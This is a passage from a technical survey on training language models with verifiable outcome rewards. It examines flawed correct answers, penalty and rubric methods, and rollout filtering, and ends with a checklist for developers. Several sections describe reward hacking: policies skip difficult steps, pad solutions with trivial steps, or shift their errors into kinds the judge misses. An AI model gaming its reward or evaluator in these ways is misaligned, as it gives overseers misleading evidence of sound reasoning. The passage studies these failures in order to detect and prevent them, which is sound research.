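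Barzilai and colleagues think most reasoning problems are more favorable than this, because a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a right answer. Their model leaves out much of what a language model does, including learning a new skill. But it suggests that the same reward could improve the reasoning of one policy and entrench the mistakes of another.

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three small models with GRPO and looked at problems that each model had initially answered correctly less than 10% of the time. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for training on outcomes.) The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, improved on 26% of these problems. On another 30%, its accuracy stayed below 10% even though it sometimes found the right answer and was rewarded.

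GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning behind the smallest model's correct answers on a scale of 0 to 5. The scores rose substantially on the problems the model learned but stayed low on many of the others. In one low-scoring solution to a problem about the volume of a solid, the model described the solid as a square, calculated an area of 256, multiplied it by an unexplained 1/8 and got the correct answer, 32.

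Chen and colleagues rewarded right answers more often by reusing earlier successes, so that every problem had one right rollout in eight, but the stubborn problems still didn't improve. They also calculated how the right answers to each problem would change the model's parameters. The changes from the stubborn problems had little in common with those from other problems, as one would expect if the right answers came from tricks that work only once. However, low success rates alone could explain part of the poor reasoning, as they could on other hard problems.

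Another small experiment appears to support Wen and colleagues but adds little evidence. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K and had GPT-4o look for errors in its right answers. On problems that only the trained model answered correctly, about 85% of its solutions had no detected error, compared with 0% for the base model. But the base model's figure had to be 0%, because it got all of these problems wrong and only right answers could count. GPT-4o's labels were also only 57.8% accurate on a test set in which half the responses had no error. Samineni and colleagues also warn that steps can look consistent without forming a valid argument.

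### Other tasks and other measures

Outcome rewards may work better in mathematics than in other fields. Uesato and colleagues expected this in 2022, reasoning that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, while in other fields bad behavior can help produce a well-rated result.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles and manipulations of grids or bits. They cut the model's written reasoning short and checked whether its answer changed, to measure how much the answer depended on the reasoning. They also tested whether another model could recover an answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. Training made answers less dependent on the reasoning on 19 tasks and harder to recover from it on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where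 accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the written steps had apparently stopped contributing to the answers. But neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid, since an invalid argument can determine the answer and be easy to follow. The results therefore show that outcome rewards can leave reasoning unused, but they don't show how often the reasoning is wrong after such training.

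*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that outcome training raised accuracy from 51% to 54% on problems that combine images and text. Meanwhile, the share of responses whose reasoning did not match their answer rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. This is worse than in the mathematics run, where the share with flawed reasoning stayed constant.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that outcome training improves behavior by changing which outputs a model produces, and leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. Verified accuracy can still rise if the model more often chooses sound solutions that it could already write. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists evidence on both sides of whether training creates new reasoning ability, including the finding that even spurious rewards can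 improve Qwen2.5 models. Most of the experiments above used Qwen models, so their results may not carry over to other families.

A developer can measure the effect in a particular run by choosing a fixed set of problems before training and saving rollouts on them at several checkpoints. People should label the reasoning in a random sample of the correct answers as sound or flawed, without knowing which checkpoint each came from. Reporting the shares of sound, flawed and wrong solutions separately for each difficulty level would distinguish a policy that reasons better from one that has only begun to answer harder problems.

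## Penalising flawed solutions during training

A developer who wants training to favour sound solutions has to let a step verifier influence the updates. But if every flagged solution counts as a wrong answer, the policy can be left with nothing to learn from on problems it cannot yet solve soundly. Several research groups have looked for ways to discourage flawed solutions without losing the early progress that such solutions allow.

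### A penalty whose effect depends on the group

Ding and colleagues use their detector in a training method called Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO). A sound solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets −1. A right answer that the detector flags gets 1 − L, where L is the penalty. GRPO compares each reward with the mean of its group, so the same penalty can have different effects in different groups.

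Suppose a group has S sound solutions, F flawed positives and W wrong answers, and the detector makes no mistakes. The mean reward is

(S + (1 − L)F − W) / (S + F + W).

A flawed positive has a negative advantage when its own reward, 1 − L, is below this mean. Multiplying both sides by the group size and cancelling (1 − L)F gives

(1 − L)(S + W) < S − W,

which rearranges to

S/W > 2/L − 1.

F has dropped out, so only the ratio of sound solutions to wrong answers matters. With L = 1, the default, training starts to discourage flawed positives once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. The table shows the advantages in three groups of eight, with the outcome reward for comparison.

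| Sound, flawed, wrong | Sound | Flawed | Wrong | Any right answer, outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 | +1.29 |
| 3, 2, 3 | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 | +0.77 |
| 5, 2, 1 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 | +0.38 |

The penalty also helps on easy problems. A group of 6 sound solutions and 2 flawed positives gives the policy no training signal under an outcome reward, because all 8 solutions earn the same reward. FAPO gives each sound solution an advantage of +0.58 and each flawed one −1.73.

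At the other extreme, a group with no sound solutions contains only two different rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty. Two flawed positives among six wrong answers each get a normalised reward of +1.73 whether L is 0 or 1. FAPO therefore keeps reinforcing flawed solutions to problems that the policy can answer correctly but never solves soundly. These problems cause the lasting gap between pass@N and verified pass@N.

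Ding and colleagues also argue that the penalty steadies training later on. Once S/W exceeds 4/L − 1, the penalty increases the standard deviation, and they conclude that updates from right answers become smaller. The group of 5, 2 and 1 is a counterexample. Its standard deviation rises from 0.66 to 0.71, but its mean falls, so the advantage of a sound solution also rises, from 0.38 to 0.71, and only the wrong answer gets a smaller update.

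Qwen2.5-32B was trained with and without the penalty. Qwen3-32B judged the reasoning behind correct answers, and people read 20 correct answers from each model on each test. The last column is calculated from the answer accuracy and the share of correct answers whose reasoning Qwen3-32B judged to be flawed.

| Test | Answer accuracy | Flawed share, model judge | Flawed, human readers | Verified accuracy |
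|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% → 42.4% | 15.5% → 7.1% | 4 of 20 → 2 of 20 | 32.9% → 39.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% → 33.5% | 10.9% → 1.7% | 1 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 26.3% → 32.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% → 53.1% | 45.7% → 42.0% | 10 of 20 → 7 of 20 | 27.7% → 30.8% |

If the judge's verdicts are correct, verified accuracy on the two AIME tests rose by more than 6 points, while answer accuracy rose by about 4. Human readers across the three tests found flaws in 15 of 60 solutions after training without the penalty and 9 of 60 after training with it, but the sample is too small to confirm an improvement, and chance could easily produce this difference. The share of flawed solutions fell least on GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on programming problems also rose, from 28.6% to 33.6%.

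A stronger penalty might have worked better. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the score was 32.1 with no penalty, 34.6 with L = 2/3, 36.8 with L = 1 and 39.6 with L = 4/3. (The paper lists the smallest and largest penalties as 1/3 and −1/3, which appear to be values of 1 − L, so the values of L here come from the formula.) At L = 4/3, training starts to discourage flawed positives when there is one sound solution for every two wrong answers.

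The detector added less than 20% to training time. Ding and colleagues ran it on separate servers and chose an early version that wrote shorter critiques. The detector writes between 3,000 and 3,800 tokens per solution, even when solutions are much longer, so its share of the total time falls as the policy writes more, from 18% for a policy averaging 1,100 tokens per solution to 10% for one averaging 12,000.

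### Scoring the whole solution against a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point marking scheme, or *rubric*, for each training problem. In the prompt, they asked for criteria a marker can observe, such as citing the theorem that links two statements, and ruled out vague ones such as "rigor" and "clear thinking". Each rubric also had to work for any valid method.

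The prompt's example is a proof that the points (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4) form a square. The student gets one point for stating a strategy, six for calculating the necessary properties, and three for linking those properties to the conclusion. Showing only that all four sides are equal does not earn all six calculation points, because a rhombus also has equal sides. Similarly, the rubrics for training problems require solutions to check preconditions, argue for the general case and connect each step to the next.

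Mang and colleagues dropped the problems that Gemini answered incorrectly, which left about 9,000 of 10,000. Gemini then used the rubrics to score sample solutions from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict those scores. This model supplied the reward during the policy's training. People checked 1,320 of Gemini's rubric scores and disagreed with 19.

The 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way reached a verified pass@1024 of 62.6% on AIME 2024 (about 19 of the 30 problems), compared with 26.7% (about 8) for the policy trained on outcomes. Miracle steps, which are unexplained jumps to a right result, fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and unchecked preconditions fell by about half. Errors irrelevant to the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions leaving more room for small slips.

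However, these error counts exclude every flawed solution that Gemini gave full marks. Mang and colleagues left these solutions out because a rubric reward cannot correct a flaw that the rubric does not detect. A policy trained to earn full marks may learn to produce such undetected flaws, and the count would then fall even if the reasoning had not improved. In a test of the smaller scoring model, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

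Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the training examples and judged the final results, so Mang and colleagues checked its judgements against human labels for 859 solutions from the two policies. Gemini flagged 93 of the 555 solutions that people considered sound (17%) and missed 9 of the 304 flawed ones (3%). Its F1 is 0.90 for recognising sound solutions and 0.85 for catching flawed ones. Its false-alarm rates for the two policies were within a point of each other, and it missed fewer flaws in the rubric-trained policy's solutions, so there is no sign that it favoured that policy.

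Human labellers found flaws in 152 of 403 solutions from the outcome-trained policy (38%) and 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained one (33%). This suggests that the flawed share changed less than the fall in miracle steps might imply, and the gap could be due to chance. A gap this small is compatible with the large rise in verified pass@1024, because that measure counts a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts is sound.

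It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from using rubrics. Gemini is a much stronger model than the policy, and its direct judgements might have worked just as well. Mang and colleagues did not test this because of the expense. They estimate that judging every step directly would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem, while writing a rubric takes one.

### Filtering rollouts and keeping the outcome reward

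Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, keep the outcome reward and use a PRM to choose which rollouts to train on. Their method, PROF, generates more rollouts than it needs and scores each one by averaging the PRM's step scores, with a penalty for solutions that have only one step or too many. It then selects from right and wrong answers separately, keeping roughly equal numbers of each. It keeps the right answers with the highest scores. One version, PROF-POS, picks the wrong answers at random, while another, PROF-BOTH, keeps those whose steps score lowest.

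Suppose PROF has to keep four rollouts from a group of 3 sound solutions, 2 flawed positives and 3 wrong answers. It keeps two rollouts with right answers and two with wrong ones. If the PRM ranks both flawed positives below the sound solutions, the filter removes them and one sound solution. In a group of 1 sound solution, 2 flawed positives and 5 wrong answers, it still keeps two rollouts with right answers, so at least one of them is a flawed positive.

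The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. For comparison, one column shows a version that adds the PRM's average step score to the outcome reward.

| Policy | Outcome reward | PRM score added | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

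PROF-POS did better than the outcome reward with all three policies. PROF-BOTH did worse than the outcome reward with Llama, perhaps because the PRM, trained on Qwen solutions, scored Llama's wrong answers less reliably. PROF still did better when Ye and colleagues trained with the outcome reward on more rollouts to match PROF's total compute.

The evidence that reasoning improved is weaker. Before training, a Claude model judged that 26% of the right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had flawed reasoning. Discarding the half of the right answers with the lowest PRM scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding half at random would remove 50%. The filter therefore reduced the flawed share only from 26% to about 18%. After training, Claude found flaws in 8% of the right answers from the policy trained with ordinary GRPO and 6% of those from the PROF policy.

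Averaging the step scores may be one reason the filter is weak. If a PRM gives the four steps of the |x| example 0.99, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.90, the average is 0.64, even though the 0.05 identifies the error. A sound solution whose steps all score 0.60 would rank below this flawed one.

PROF-POS trained the 7-billion-parameter policy to an average accuracy of 51.0% with a weaker PRM, Skywork-1.5B, and 50.6% with the stronger PRM. Yet Skywork-1.5B located only 18% of the errors in ProcessBench's flawed positives, while the stronger PRM located 56%. Gains in answer accuracy are therefore poor evidence that a filter is removing flawed solutions.

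The drop from 26% before training to 8% after ordinary GRPO would support the argument that outcome rewards improve reasoning, but Ding and colleagues found that the share stayed at about 30% when they trained the same base model. The two studies used different judges and problems.

The three methods also differ in what they cost and in what happens when the verifier is wrong:

| | FAPO | Rubric reward | PROF |
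|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Answer, minus a penalty if flagged | Score from 0 to 10 for the whole solution | Answer only, on the rollouts kept |
| Effect of a false alarm | Can push the policy away from a sound solution | Lowers a sound solution's reward | May drop a sound solution from the update |
| Group with only right answers | Favours the unflagged ones | Favours the higher-scoring ones | Teaches nothing |
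| Main extra cost | A critique of each right answer | A rubric per problem and a score per rollout | Unused rollouts and PRM scoring |

### Why paying for good steps goes wrong

Rewarding individual steps gives the policy more information than rewarding the answer, but also more ways to earn reward without reasoning better. Ding and colleagues tried a reward equal to the share of steps before the first detected error. Accuracy rose at first, then stalled because the policy learned to write only the steps it was confident about.

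A policy can earn more reward by leaving out a step than by risking an error in it. Suppose a solution has four steps and the policy gets the second one wrong 30% of the time. If it writes all four, it earns 1 when the second step is right and 1/4 when it is wrong, an average of 0.775. If it leaves that step out and the detector accepts the gap, it earns 1 every time. The reward therefore encourages unexplained jumps, one of the flaws it should remove.

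*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) found similar behaviour on mathematics problems with images. It tested adding PRM scores to the reward in two ways, as an average over the whole solution and as a separate score for each step. Both gave lower accuracy than ordinary GRPO, and solutions became shorter. The paper attributes this to the PRM's training labels, which mark every step after an error as bad. The PRM therefore tends to give later steps lower scores, and the policy can avoid those scores by stopping early.

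In one of the paper's examples, three neighbouring angles are in the ratio 2:3:4, and the bisectors of the first and last are 84° apart. The problem asks for the first angle. The policy restates the ratio, notes the bisectors and writes that it will set up an equation. It then multiplies 84° by 2/9 and answers 18.66°. The bisectors enclose six of the nine parts, so each part is 14° and the correct answer is 28°. The opening steps contain no errors and earn good scores, but they make no progress towards the answer.

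In experiments by Ye and colleagues, adding PRM scores led the policy to write longer solutions with verbose, repetitive steps, and its test accuracy fell below that of ordinary GRPO. Averaging the step scores can explain both outcomes. With the scores above, the flawed |x| solution averages 0.64. Adding four trivial steps that score 0.99 each raises the average to 0.81, and deleting the faulty step raises it to 0.83.

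*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* avoids this by using the PRM only to decide whether to apply a fixed penalty. If any step scores at least 30% lower than the previous one, a right answer earns 0.5 instead of 1. Wrong answers earn 0. Because GRPO standardises rewards, these values have the same effect as 1, 0 and −1, the FAPO rewards with L = 1. The method improved accuracy on six benchmarks by an average of 6.8% over the starting model, compared with 3.1% for ordinary GRPO.

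The two studies disagree about stronger penalties. The table converts the penalties in the image study to the FAPO scale.

| Penalty L | FAPO, 7B policy | Image problems, average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | – | 57.9 |
| 0.67 | 34.6 | – |
| 1 | 36.8 | 58.2 |
| 1.33 | 39.6 | – |
| 1.4 | – | 57.5 |
| 2 | – | 56.3 |

Scores on image problems were highest at L = 1 and lowest at L = 2, where a doubtful right answer receives no more reward than a wrong one. The paper warns that a large penalty relies too heavily on the PRM. FAPO's detector may have been accurate enough to support a larger penalty, but the models, problems and tests also differed. A developer should start at L = 1 and test values above and below it.

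Some step rewards compare the model's steps with a reference solution and need no verifier. Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions about images. When their reward was the sum of separate scores for format, answer and steps, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 44.9%, but the share of reference steps that the model covered fell from 35% to 28%. The model could earn most of the reward from the answer alone.

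They then made credit for steps depend on the answer. A right answer earned 0.65 plus up to 0.35 for matching steps, while a wrong one could earn at most 0.105. Training with this reward after an initial phase without step rewards raised accuracy to 47.5% and coverage to 49%. But higher coverage doesn't show that the steps are valid, because the test counts two steps as matching if a language model gives them sufficiently similar numerical representations, and "3x = −15" could easily match "3x = 15". A policy could also earn 0.65 for a right answer without any matching steps.

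In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-0.5B for the share of its calculations that matched the reference solution to a GSM8K problem. This raised accuracy to 63.7%, compared with 53.8% for an outcome reward. The gain is plausible because the reference solution gives the policy much more information than the answer alone, and its last calculation usually produces the answer. However, in samples of 45 solutions per policy, only 22% had valid reasoning under the step reward, compared with 40% under the outcome reward, a gap that could be due to chance. The step-reward policy wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. Mixing 90% step reward with 10% outcome reward gave 60% valid reasoning and 61.1% accuracy.

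### False alarms and corrected mistakes

A false alarm can do more damage in training than in a filter for finished solutions. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are sound and the detector flags one of them. Under FAPO, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. A smaller penalty would produce the same advantages, because standardisation divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks in proportion to the penalty. An outcome reward would have scored all eight rollouts equally and left the policy unchanged.

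FAPO's trained detector flags about 6% of sound solutions. If its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one solution in nearly 40% of groups where every solution is sound. At the 72B PRM's false-alarm rate of 14%, the figure would be 70%. Random false alarms would mostly add noise, but if they concentrate on one kind of solution, such as a terse but valid proof or an unusual method, training will teach the policy to avoid it.

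Ding and colleagues have some evidence that false alarms matter. They trained one policy with their finished detector and another with the original model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The original model misses fewer flaws but raises about three times as many false alarms, and the policy trained with it performed worse. This suggests that accepting more false alarms to miss fewer errors, as Agrawal and colleagues did, can be a bad trade when the verifier supplies a training reward.

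Self-correction creates a similar problem, because a detector that looks for the first error will flag a solution even if a later step corrects that error. Ding and colleagues accept this and regard reliance on long self-corrections as a kind of flaw once the policy can solve a problem directly. They report that FAPO's solutions became shorter during training.

Shorter solutions take less compute, but the penalty can remove the incentive to correct mistakes that don't make the final answer wrong. In the |x| example, a policy that writes "3x = −15" and never corrects it gets a reward of 0 if L = 1. A policy that adds "Wait, 3x = 15" also gets 0, because the first error is still in step 1. If the problem asked for x, the correction would still increase the reward, because the uncorrected solution would get −1.

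A developer who wants the model to keep correcting itself should penalise only errors left uncorrected at the end of the solution. The detector then needs training labels that show which errors were later corrected, because an instruction in its prompt to ignore corrected errors may not override what it learned from labels that mark only the first error. Shao and colleagues also rewarded the model for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them.

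### When the same judge trains the policy and marks the results

A policy trained against a judge learns to avoid what that judge flags, so the judge's count of flaws will tend to fall even if the reasoning does not improve. Suppose 30 of 100 solutions with correct answers contain flawed reasoning, 15 with arithmetic slips and 15 with unexplained jumps. A judge that catches every slip but no jumps will flag 15 of them. If training leads the policy to replace each slip with a jump, the judge will flag none, although 30 solutions are still flawed.

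Qwen3-32B had both roles in the FAPO study, and the detector trained on its labels probably shares many of its blind spots. This makes the small human check more important. People would need to read about 220 correct answers from each policy, rather than 20, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a flawed share of 15.5% from one of 7.1%.

Ye and colleagues used a Qwen PRM to filter rollouts and a Claude model to judge the results, which is a better arrangement, but two models can still miss the same errors, and Claude's verdicts do not replace human labels. Ye and colleagues also sampled continuations from each step and found that more of them reached the right answer with the PROF policy. However, this test, like a Monte Carlo label, would not reveal the sign error in the |x| example.

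### Checks before and during training

Before training, a developer should make these checks in order:

1. **Test the verifier on the policy's own right answers.** People should label a sample at each difficulty level, including corrected mistakes, terse solutions and unusual methods. Report missed errors and false alarms by type, because training can amplify a small but consistent mistake.
2. **Calculate the updates for typical groups.** Include a group with no sound solutions, a group with only right answers, and an entirely sound group with one false alarm. If the reward pushes the policy the wrong way on paper, no amount of tuning elsewhere will fix it.
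3. **Try to cheat the reward by editing solutions.** Delete a difficult step, add several trivial ones, or replace the working with the bare answer. None of these edits should raise the reward. Correcting a mistake should raise it, or at least not lower it.
4. **Reserve a separate judge and set of problems for evaluation.** The judge should come from a different model family and should have played no part in labelling the verifier's training data. People should measure its error rates too.
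5. **Prepare a comparison run with an outcome reward.** Give it the same computing budget, including the time the other run spends on the verifier or on rollouts it discards. Otherwise, extra computation could explain the improvement.

The first part of the run should be short, because reward hacking often appears early. While it continues, the developer should watch for these signs:

6. **Changes in length and number of steps.** A rising reward with fewer steps suggests that the policy is skipping difficult work. A rising reward with longer, repetitive solutions suggests padding. Read examples before deciding, since better reasoning can also change the length.
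7. **A fall in flags that people cannot confirm.** At each checkpoint, people should read random right answers from both the flagged and the accepted solutions, without knowing which are which. If the verifier's flawed share falls but theirs does not, the policy has probably found errors that the verifier misses. Pause the run, label those solutions and retrain the verifier.
8. **Loss of valid behaviour.** Track how often the policy corrects itself and how many different methods it uses on the same problem. If either drops sharply, check the verifier's false alarms on those solutions.

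The developer should then choose a checkpoint by its verified accuracy on the reserved problems, using human labels to correct the separate judge's estimate. The flawed share alone is not enough, because a policy can lower it by answering only the problems that are easy for it.
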